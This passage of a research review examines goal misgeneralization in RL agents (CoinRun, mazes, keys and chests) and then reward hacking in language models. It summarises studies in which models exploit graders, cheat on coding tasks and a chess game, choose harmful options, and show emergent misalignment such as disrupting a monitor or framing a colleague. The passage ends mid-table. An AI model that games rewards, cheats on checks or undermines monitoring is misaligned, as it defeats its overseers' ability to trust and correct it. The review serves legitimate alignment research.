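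The agent's attempts to reach the icons for the rest of the episode are weaker evidence than they seem, because the network has no memory and can't learn during an episode that the icons are out of reach. Even an agent with a genuine goal of collecting keys could get stuck this way. But the agent is holding keys at that point and has chests left to open, so at least in those moments, the sight of keys influences it more than the chests do.

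### What the surplus keys cost

Collecting every key before opening any chest does little harm in training and more in the test. Suppose, for example, that moving between any two objects takes ten steps. The most efficient agent alternates between keys and chests, and opens its three chests at steps 20, 40 and 60. Another agent collects every key first.

In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, the second agent has all the keys by step 30 and opens chests at steps 40, 50 and 60. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, it needs 100 steps for the keys and opens the chests at steps 110, 120 and 130. The seven surplus keys have delayed each chest by 70 steps. If the discount factor is 0.99, each chest is then worth only about half as much as it would have been without them:

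$$0.99^{70} \approx 0.49$$

Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, however, and so did Abdel Sadek and colleagues. With that factor, a delay of 70 steps costs only about 7%. The total losses compared with the efficient agent are:

| Conditions | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 | 10% | 56% |
| Discount factor 0.999 | 1% | 8% |
| Discount factor 0.999, episode ends after 128 steps | 1% | 38% |

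The real loss in training is probably even smaller than in the left-hand column, because chests are so common that the agent will often run into one on its way to the next key. Training therefore puts only slight pressure on the agent to stop collecting keys first. In the test, the agent loses reward mostly because of the time limit, which in this example runs out before it can open the third chest. Without a limit, it would earn 92% of what the efficient agent earns, which is hardly the low reward that the definition of goal misgeneralization requires.

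Langosco and colleagues report that their agent's average return was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. At their discount factor, delay alone would be unlikely to cause a large drop. Either the agent left many chests closed, perhaps because it was chasing the icons, or the test mazes had fewer chests it could open. The ratio of keys to chests isn't enough to determine which. An agent can open at most five chests with either 5 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 5 chests, but the maximum would differ between training and test mazes if the total number of objects did.

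### The rebuilt version

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the task in a 13-by-13 grid. Their training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. An episode ends when the agent has opened as many chests as the level allows, or after 128 steps. The agent sees the whole maze, so it could in principle compare the numbers of keys and chests.

In this version, the agent receives the maze as a stack of grids rather than a picture. One grid marks the keys still in the maze and another marks the keys in the inventory, so the agent can't confuse the two just because they look alike. This makes the version a useful check on the inventory problem.

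To describe the proxy, the researchers defined a reward that pays for keys as well as chests:

$$\tilde{R} = (1-\eta) \times \text{keys collected} + \eta \times \text{chests opened}, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1$$

With a smaller $\eta$, an agent pursuing this reward would make longer detours for keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues never trained an agent on this reward. They also didn't use it to score their agents, because the right value of $\eta$ is hard to determine. They instead measured the average number of keys in the inventory, reasoning that an agent with at most three chests to open has little use for more than three keys.

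Agents that earned little in the key-rich levels tended to carry many keys, and nearly all did well in levels like those from training. The researchers conclude that the agents were still capable and were pursuing the proxy goal. The result also suggests that agents can overcollect keys without mistaking inventory icons for keys in the maze. Ordinary training led to overcollecting unless around a tenth of the training levels were key-rich.

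An agent can accumulate keys without valuing them for their own sake. It picks up every key it touches, so an agent that wandered a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests would end up carrying several. In training, with 10 chests in a small maze, a chest was usually nearby, so the agent may never have learned to find a distant one. Its unused keys could then result from poor searching, which is a capability failure. To rule this out, researchers could count how often the agent turns away from a nearby chest to fetch a key it doesn't need.

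Some early key collection is also sensible, since a short detour for a second key can save a longer trip later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests to find the highest possible return for a level. The original proposal for the environment included comparing the trained agent with two hand-written agents, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible, but neither team reports having done this.

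### Shields without monsters

The agent that collected more shields than it needed, described earlier, provides a similar test, because a grid without monsters is like a maze with keys but no chests. Shah and colleagues trained it on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. The agent received a reward of +1 for each apple and -1 for each collision with a monster. It received no reward for shields, but each shield could destroy one monster.

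Over 100 test episodes, the agent collected on average more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields only about as often as a random agent once the monsters were gone, so the extra shields were not accidental. The agent also gave up reward to collect them, because it could have spent that time collecting apples.

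Shah and colleagues place the agent's goal somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there are monsters. The agent had apparently only partly learned when shields are useful. This makes it more plausible that agents keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. It doesn't show that they value the means for its own sake, since the agent had rarely seen a grid without monsters and may not have learned that shields are useless there.

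### When a reward mixes means with ends

How much harm can it do to value a means for its own sake? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small amount of such value can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step.
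- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal has a large reward $M$, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The best policy is always to move on. Now suppose that someone writes a reward function that also gives the instrumental goal a twentieth of $M$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$ (invented values), the average rewards per step are:

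| Policy | True reward | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximizes the mixed reward stays at the instrumental goal forever, because moving on would mean a long wait in the common state. More generally, Marklund and colleagues consider any reward function $\hat r$ that is equivalent, apart from its scale and zero point, to

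$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ measures how much future reward each state promises. However small the share $\beta$ is, the best policy for $\hat r$ earns a true reward of −1 per step if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. The theorem covers only this example, but the authors expect similar problems wherever two conditions hold. States with high reward must be hard to revisit, and there must be states that promise high reward, earn little themselves and are easy to revisit.

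They illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to play the game using a reward function learned from human feedback, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

The analysis concerns agents that successfully maximize a faulty reward function, but the keys-and-chests agent had a correct one, which rewarded only opening chests. The analysis therefore can't explain why such an agent would come to value keys. It can only help to predict what happens if the agent does, and in this game the harm is limited. Chests satisfy the condition on high-reward states because the agent can open each one only once. But the agent can also collect each key only once, so after ten keys, no keys are left to distract it.

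An agent that valued holding keys enough, rather than collecting them, would leave the chests closed, because opening a chest uses up a key. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained does open chests, which suggests that it doesn't value held keys that highly. Its attempts to reach the inventory icons resemble the behavior of the agent stuck on the ladder, but there is no faulty reward for it to collect at the icons.

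### Tests that would separate the explanations

Several changes to the maze would help:

| Change | Values keys in themselves | Overestimates their usefulness | Moves towards images of keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chests | Collects keys | Ignores keys if it notices that there are no chests | Collects keys |
| Surplus keys at the end of long detours | Makes the detours, however many chests are left | Makes fewer detours as chests run out | Heads for visible keys, whatever the length of the path |
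| A visible key that it can't reach | Goes to one that it can reach | Goes to one that it can reach | Presses towards the nearest image |
| Keys with a new appearance | Collects them if it recognizes them | Collects them if it recognizes them | Ignores them |

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published any of these tests for keys and chests. The shields experiment is the closest equivalent to removing the chests, and the separate inventory grid is relevant to the confusion about icons.

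The long detours would be the most useful test, because each of the three explanations predicts different behavior. Adding distance is also a better way to make keys less worthwhile than subtracting reward for each one. The trained agent no longer learns and doesn't observe its reward, so subtracting reward wouldn't change its behavior. Tests using keys with a new appearance are harder to interpret, since an agent that ignored them might want keys but fail to recognize them.

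## How much training diversity removes the proxy?

The share of training levels that must distinguish the proxy from the intended goal to remove the proxy varies by task. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In two of three gridworlds studied later, agents kept pursuing the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training, while in the third about 1% was enough.

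### Early measurements in CoinRun and the maze

The 2% figure comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained several CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different percentage of its training levels. They then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly. The failure was much less common at 2%, and rarer still at higher percentages. If these agents trained on 100,000 levels like the others, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

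As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, nobody tried a share between 0 and 2% in that experiment, so a smaller one might have worked nearly as well. The failure also did not disappear. A reader of an early version of the graph estimated that the failure rate fell to about a third. The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when random coins were more common, so weaker play might explain part of the improvement.

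Shah and colleagues varied where the coin could be rather than how often it moved. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere. They call this mild diversity, but the coin was away from the end in about two thirds of the training levels. Coin positions came in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the range contained three positions, only one of them at the very end. However, this agent passed a harder test than the one in the 2% experiment, where the added training levels were of the same kind as the test levels. It had never trained with a coin in the first four fifths of a level.

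In the maze, widening the range of cheese positions helped much less. As Langosco and colleagues increased the size of the cheese region from 1 to 16, agents got better at finding cheese outside it, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

With a 5-by-5 region, most training levels penalize going to the corner and staying there, but hardly any penalize going to the region and taking the cheese there. The share of levels that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal therefore depends on which proxy is meant, and removing one proxy can leave a slightly different one in place.

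The CoinRun agent could also have learned to run to the last fifth of the level and look for the coin there. It didn't, possibly because the camera follows the agent, so a coin halfway along looks much like a coin near the end. But the maze agent sees the whole maze, so cheese in an unfamiliar place looks different.

### Distinguishing levels, formally

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the idea of a distinguishing level precise. Let $\theta$ be a level, $R$ the intended reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy reward. $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the discounted return that a policy $\pi$ can expect in that level under $R$. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended objective:

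$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

It is $C$-distinguishing, for a constant $C \ge 0$, if some policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short on the intended objective:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C$$

If $C$ is 0, every level belongs to one class or the other. If $C$ is larger, levels on which the proxy costs only a little belong to neither. In a maze where the intended objective is the cheese and the proxy is the corner, the definitions work out as follows for $C = 0$:

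| Level | Distinguishing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | No | The shortest path to the corner is the shortest path to the cheese |
| Cheese elsewhere, agent can reach both | Yes | The agent can go to the corner and stay there |
| Cheese elsewhere, walls block the corner | Yes | No policy earns any proxy reward, so all are equally good for the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese |
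| Walls block the cheese | No | No policy can earn the intended reward |

The third row shows why the full name of the class is "possibly proxy-distinguishing". An agent heading for the corner might still pick up the cheese in such a level by accident, in which case training would not correct its goal.

In the training distribution, a share $\alpha$ of the levels are $C$-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, the agent faces a larger share $\beta$ of $C$-distinguishing levels. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

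### Why rare counterexamples may not be enough

Standard reinforcement learning tries to maximize expected value, which is the average return over the training distribution $\Lambda$:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[V^R(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

Real training stops short of the maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider all policies within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of it. They scale rewards so that the return in each level lies between 0 and 1. They first prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy after the shift and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best possible intended return.

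To prove this, they construct a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition. On distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most

$$(1-\alpha)\times 0 + \alpha \times 1 = \alpha \le \varepsilon$$

After the shift, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels, which gives the $\beta C$.

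When $\alpha = 0.02$, the share from the CoinRun experiment, a policy that ignores the intended objective loses at most 0.02 of normalized training return, so it counts as near-optimal for any tolerance of 0.02 or more. If every level after the shift is distinguishing and $C$ is 0.5, the same policy loses more than half of the maximum return.

The loss in training can be much smaller than $\alpha$. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained with the coin always at the end still collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins. Compared with an agent that collected every coin, and leaving discounting aside, it would lose about 0.41 on each level with a random coin. With such coins in 2% of levels, the average loss is

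$$0.02 \times 0.41 \approx 0.008$$

If the proxy policy loses $L$ on an average distinguishing level, it is near-optimal whenever $\alpha L \le \varepsilon$. The condition $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ is the special case in which nothing is known about $L$, so $\alpha > \varepsilon$ does not guarantee that the proxy disappears.

The theorem proves that goal misgeneralization is possible, not that training will produce it. Many other policies lie within the same tolerance, including ones that pursue the intended objective. The inductive biases of the network and the algorithm, which the theorem doesn't account for, determine which policy training finds. The theorem is therefore compatible with the CoinRun result, in which training mostly found the intended objective even though pursuing the proxy would have reduced the return by less than 1%.

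### Why minimizing the worst regret works in theory

Regret is the return that a policy loses in a level compared with the best policy for that level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

The minimax expected regret objective is to make the average regret as small as possible on whichever distribution of levels makes it largest:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

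The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best intended return after the shift, whatever the shift is. The argument has three steps:

1. The agent sees the whole level, so a single policy can behave optimally in each one. That policy has no regret anywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.
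2. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$.
3. The levels after the shift are one of the distributions that the worst case covers, so the regret there is also at most $\varepsilon$.

The share $\alpha$ does not affect this. A policy that pursues the proxy may lose only 0.02 on average in training, but the worst distribution for it consists entirely of distinguishing levels. If it loses 0.5 on each of those, its worst-case regret is at least 0.5, and it fails the test for any smaller tolerance. Conversely, if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution, its worst-case regret must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

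Nobody needs to know the proxy in advance, but the set of levels has to contain the situations the agent will later face, and the reward has to be correct in all of them. The guarantee also weakens if the agent sees only part of a level, as in CoinRun. Two levels may look the same at first but require opposite moves, so no policy can be best in both. Some regret is then unavoidable, and once the agent's regret on easier levels is below the unavoidable regret on the worst ones, it may have no incentive to improve on the easier levels.

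Defining the worst case by regret rather than return matters because the levels with the lowest return include mazes where walls block the cheese, and an agent learns nothing from those. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected levels for low return, about 80% of the selected mazes were unsolvable under most training distributions, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes. The resulting agents did badly even on levels like those from training. An unsolvable maze has no regret, so selection by regret tends to discard it.

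### Ordinary training in three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then varied $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1 in three 13-by-13 gridworlds, and included 0 and 1 for comparison. In "cheese in the corner", the cheese is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and in a random place in distinguishing levels. In "cheese on a dish", the cheese and the dish are either together or apart, and touching either one ends the episode. The third task is their version of keys and chests, where the distinguishing levels are the key-rich ones.

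The researchers trained the agents with PPO for 200 million steps, or 400 million for keys and chests. In ordinary training, which they call domain randomization, each round used a new batch of random levels. They then tested the agents on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. A few of these levels are unsolvable, so the return of the agents with $\alpha = 1$ indicates how much to expect.

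| Task | Approximate share at which ordinary training stopped misgeneralizing |
|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 10% |
| Keys and chests | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% |

Below these shares, agents earned little of the intended reward on distinguishing levels but still did well on non-distinguishing ones. In the two cheese tasks, they also reached the corner or the dish more often, so a general loss of skill is unlikely to explain the low reward.

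The number of different counterexamples can't explain the contrast with CoinRun. The two cheese tasks used 256 new levels for every 32,768 steps, or about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps. When 1% of the levels came from the distinguishing generator, an agent trained on roughly 16,000 of them and still went to the corner. The CoinRun agents probably had only about 2,000 counterexamples, though they played them repeatedly.

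### Choosing levels by regret

If distinguishing levels are rare, training can use them more often once it finds them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that do this by estimating regret. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay (PLR), alternates between two kinds of round:

- In some rounds, the program generates levels from the usual distribution and estimates the agent's regret on them. It keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 levels, without training on them yet.
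- In the other rounds, the agent trains on levels from the store, and the program updates their regret estimates.

If 0.1% of levels are distinguishing and the program generates a million levels, about 1,000 will be distinguishing. If the agent ignores the cheese and the program therefore keeps all 1,000, they fill about a quarter of the store. Assuming the agent draws evenly from the store, it now trains on distinguishing levels about 250 times as often as before. Once it has learned to get the cheese, its regret on these levels falls and other levels can replace them.

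The second method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to levels from the store and keeps the changed levels that have high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could move a wall or the mouse but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. They could produce many variants of a distinguishing level the program had already found.

Both methods need the best possible return in a level to calculate regret. The researchers compared a realistic estimate, the highest return the agent had achieved in that level, with the exact value from an algorithm that solves each maze. The exact value requires knowledge of the task that is not usually available.

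In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every combination of method and estimate prevented goal misgeneralization at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed. Some also worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact values was robust in all three tasks at every positive share, down to 0.001%. PLR with the realistic estimate was the least robust combination overall.

The biggest failure was in keys and chests, where ACCEL with the realistic estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom gets a high return there by luck. Suppose it could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2. But its best result so far equals its current one, so the estimate is 0 and the program discards the level. The estimate is therefore lowest in levels where the agent has never found a better result.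 ACCEL then worsens the problem by multiplying the wrong levels.

No selection method can find distinguishing levels that never occur. When $\alpha$ was 0, the agents misgeneralized unless ACCEL's edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese to a random place. ACCEL succeeded with such edits, but the researchers had then supplied the missing variation through the editing rules instead of the level generator.

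### A map of cheese positions

An agent's average return can hide whether it has abandoned the proxy everywhere or only in some places. To check, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze layout with a fixed starting point and made 122 versions, each with the cheese on a different square. They ran agents from the cheese-in-the-corner experiment in every version and coloured each square by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

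In the maps, the proportion of cheese positions where the agent succeeded rose gradually with a higher $\alpha$ or a more advanced method. Some agents that did well elsewhere still failed to get the cheese in certain positions. An intermediate average return can therefore come from an agent that reliably gets the cheese in some positions and misses it in others, much like the maze agents trained with cheese near the corner.

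The maps cover only one layout and the agent from the first of eight seeds for each training setup. They also show the agent's return, not where it ended up, so a blind spot could mean that the agent went to the corner or got stuck. Recording the agent's final position in each version would distinguish the two.

### Why 2% is not a constant

The measurements differ in what the researchers varied as well as in the result:

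| Experiment | Variation in training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Random coin in 2% of levels | Failure much rarer, smaller shares untested |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level | Agent collects coins anywhere |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Cheese in a region around the corner | Location remains a proxy until the region is quite large |
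| Cheese in the corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Cheese anywhere in a share of levels | Proxy persists up to about 10% |
| Keys and chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | More keys than chests in a share of levels | Proxy persists up to about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Cheese and dish apart in a share of levels | About 1% is enough |

Three further experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the threshold can move even within one task.

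Longer training somewhat lowers the share needed. In cheese on a dish, agents with a share of 0.1% misgeneralized after 200 million steps of ordinary training but gradually stopped as training continued. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should bring the agent closer to the maximum and so reduce the tolerance $\varepsilon$. At lower shares, extra training helped less and less. Even 1,500 million steps did not achieve what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. Those methods take about twice as much computing time per run, because they also run the agent on levels without training it on them, but this is still far less computing time than the extra training takes.

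The amount of diversity that ordinary training needs depends heavily on how prominent the proxy is. In the main experiments, six identical grids in the agent's input marked the dish, but only one marked the cheese. The researchers added the copies to make the dish easier to learn. When they used a single grid for the dish, even ordinary training was somewhat robust at small shares. More copies made ordinary training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The 1% threshold for this task therefore depends on how the researchers chose to display the dish. In CoinRun or a real application, nobody directly sets how prominent a proxy is for a network, and it is hard to measure before training.

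The choice of distinguishing levels also matters. In a variant of cheese in the corner, the distinguishing levels had the cheese only within a certain distance of the corner, while the test levels had it anywhere. Ordinary training did badly for every size of this region, even the whole maze, so the share of distinguishing levels was evidently too small for it. The regret-based methods selected distinguishing levels more often, and in some cases their agents learned to find cheese anywhere. A few distinguishing levels with cheese near the corner can therefore be enough for an agent to learn to find it in a much wider range of positions, but only if the agent trains on them often enough.

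Differences between the games probably contribute too. A CoinRun agent that runs right passes many coins and picks up some by accident, so training can often reward it for touching a coin in an unfamiliar place. A mouse that heads for the corner of a maze may rarely touch cheese that lies elsewhere. No experiment has isolated this factor, and the networks, levels and measures of success differ too much between the studies to attribute the gap between 2% and 10% to any one cause.

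In all of these experiments, the researchers add variation they already know is relevant. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with more diverse training is that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before they deploy a system. For example, randomizing the coin's position is obvious only after someone has seen an agent run past the coin.

### Learning from new levels without rewards

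Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct a CoinRun agent without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), works in four stages:

1. The agent trains with the coin always at the end and records which situations bring reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with the coin at a random place, moving mainly right, and saves images from the first 50 steps of each. It receives no rewards there.
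3. The algorithm compares these images with the earlier ones and produces two candidate reward functions that both fit the original training. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looks at an example image for each candidate and picks the right one. The agent then trains for 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

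The researchers also tested a "prudent" version that skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two candidates. Each agent played 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy that moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, with the human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement because it exceeds the simple policy by 16.2 percentage points, while ordinary training exceeds that policy by only 3.6. The gain over ordinary training is 12.6 points. The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The researchers give no comparison with an agent trained with real rewards on randomly placed coins, which would show how many of those misses are due to the difficulty of the game.

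In the example level, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. This suggests that the ACE agent did not just become better at surviving.

The result can't be compared directly with the 2% and 10% thresholds. The agent had no rewarded counterexamples, but it had images from the new levels and further training in them, so this was not a zero-shot test. The human choice also adds information about the intended reward, even if only one bit. The method works only if the coin is among the candidates the algorithm produces. Two obvious candidates were enough here, but a task with many proxies might need many more, and the right one could be missing. ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and a coauthor were at the company Aligned AI, so independent researchers can't easily test it on the maze or on keys and chests.

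## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning carry a proxy into new settings?

Language models can carry a proxy into settings quite unlike those they trained in, but how far it carries depends on the model and the proxy. Small models that trained on maths questions whose answer was always option A also chose A in questions about biology and management. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also cheated on similar tasks, and less predictably on others. A new task for a language model usually changes the wording, the tools and the stakes together, which is a much bigger change than moving a coin, so it is harder to tell which part of the change affected the model's behaviour.

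### Correct and flawed rewards

A language model first learns to predict the text in a huge collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, it then writes answers or code, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be another model or a program, such as a set of tests for the code.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the grader rewards only what the designers want and the model still learns something else, as in CoinRun. In reward hacking, the model exploits a grader that also rewards something unwanted, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Most of the evidence on language models is about reward hacking. Training in those studies rewarded the proxy directly, so they can't show that a model will learn a wrong goal from a correct reward, but they can help to show whether the model has learned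 one general aim or a collection of tricks.

### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran the closest equivalent of CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. The reward was correct, although the title mentions reward hacking. They turned maths problems into 1,266 multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at A, so choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problem. They trained control models on the same questions with the options shuffled, then tested all the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

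Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, while its control chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, although their training reward was just as ambiguous.

Some of the affected models could still do the maths. In about 19% of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B, the written reasoning reached the correct number but the model then picked a wrong option, usually A. That figure comes from a simple check on the final number in the reasoning. It was 66% when another language model judged the reasoning instead, so the true rate is quite uncertain.

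The training schedule may have encouraged the shortcut. In the first stage the models answered with only a letter, and in the second they gave the letter before their reasoning. Small models can rarely solve such problems without working through them, so choosing A was probably a much easier way to earn reward. The models may already have learned the shortcut by the time they were allowed to reason first.

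Mishra and colleagues then tested the models on 50 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, in subjects such as biology and management. The Qwen2.5-1.5B models chose A on 72–80% of them, compared with 24–32% for the controls. The standard error is only about 6 percentage points. The researchers also gave the models a choice between honest work and something harmful. One model picked the harmful option in 84% of 50 attempts when that option was A, and never when it was B. The controls almost never picked it in either position.

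The rule "choose A" therefore explains the model's behaviour in three very different settings, but it is so simple that a habit would explain the results as well as a goal would. The letter A also marked the first option each time, so we can't tell whether the model had learned to choose a letter or a position. The same kind of ambiguity exists between moving right and reaching the wall.

Further training on 200 batches of shuffled maths questions removed much of the shortcut in some models, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions. So counterexamples in one subject do not necessarily remove a proxy in others.

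### What the model brings to reinforcement learning

CoinRun agents start with random weights, whereas a language model has already learned many ways of behaving before reinforcement learning begins. This training may simply make one of them more common. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which this happens.

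Researchers first taught a small model to answer under two names, using each about half the time. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. It refused the B questions because it now almost always answered as Alice.

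The researchers planted the two policies, so the experiment shows only that such a failure is possible. But their mathematical model of it also explains how earlier training could decide between two policies that earn the same reward. Let $w_i$ be the share of the time that the model follows policy $i$, and $r_i$ the average reward of that policy. The shares depend on adjustable numbers $\eta_i$:

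$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}, \qquad \frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Here $\bar r = \sum_i w_i r_i$ is the average reward overall. The number $\eta_i$ rises for any policy that does better than average, and it rises faster if the policy is already common. The policy's share can still shrink if a rival's number rises faster. For two policies with the same, highest reward $r^*$,

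$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2} = (w_1 - w_2)(r^* - \bar r)$$

so whichever has the larger share pulls further ahead while worse policies remain. Suppose two perfect policies start with shares of 30% and 20%, and a worthless one has the other 50%. By the time the worthless policy has fallen to 1%, the first two have shares of about 82% and 17%. If one of them pursues a proxy and the other the intended objective, the reward has not chosen between them at all. A proxy that persists across many settings may therefore owe its persistence to pretraining.

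### A set of tricks or a general aim?

The remaining experiments that train models to cheat all use flawed rewards. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks with exploitable graders, and the models discovered the exploits themselves. Both then cheated more than the same models without this training in several unfamiliar tests, including a chess game against a strong program. The increase was uneven, with much more cheating on coding tasks than on others, and the models sometimes missed exploits that the researchers considered obvious.

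Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of strategies and a mild inclination to use them. They argue that a general drive for reward should have raised cheating fairly evenly wherever there was reward to gain.

That argument holds only if the models could find the opportunities. In one test, a maze, a model could have discovered by looking through the files that the reward function was exploitable. It rarely looked, but when it did, it exploited what it found. A model with a strong general aim and poor search skills would behave much the same way. Yudelson and Ivanov accept that limited capability may be part of the explanation.

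Other results also fit tricks that work best close to home:

- Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the smaller GPT-OSS-20b on some of the same tasks. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on short coding problems whose tests contradicted the instructions. On larger software tasks and on single-turn tasks it rose only slightly, though the model already cheated often on the single-turn tasks.
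- In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating learned on a number puzzle spread to two sets of programming problems. It was rarer on the harder set, where cheating successfully is also harder.
- EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes difficulty in getting Qwen 3 models to cheat through reinforcement learning at all. In separate experiments with supervised training, on examples rather than rewards, GPT-OSS models spread the tendency across coding problems much more readily.

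The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) links cheating to reinforcement learning more directly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, exploited graders substantially more often than its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks. This suggests that the training contributes to cheating, but it doesn't show what the model is aiming for when it cheats.

Prompts also complicate the question, because a coding task usually tells the model what counts as success, while a CoinRun agent gets no instructions. A model that cheats in a new task might be taking the prompt's goal too literally rather than pursuing one it acquired in training. Yudelson and Ivanov saw essentially no bad behaviour in tests where the model couldn't at least guess what would be rewarded. Partway through training, they also added a prompt that strictly forbade cheating. Cheating fell only briefly before recovering,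 because the reward still favoured it.

### Misbehaviour beyond cheating

Some models trained to cheat on coding tasks also misbehave in ways that are unrelated to passing tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If this is common, "make the tests pass" is too narrow a description of what these models learned.

The best-known result is from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, who took coding tasks that models could cheat on from the company's real training and trained models on them. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, those models misbehaved consistently across all the evaluations, which included sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Preventing the cheating, making safety training more diverse, and changing how the training prompts framed cheating each reduced the misbehavior.

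Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models and three known exploits. In one version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the exploits. Two of the four models then learned to cheat, and misbehaved at these rates:

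| Model and run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
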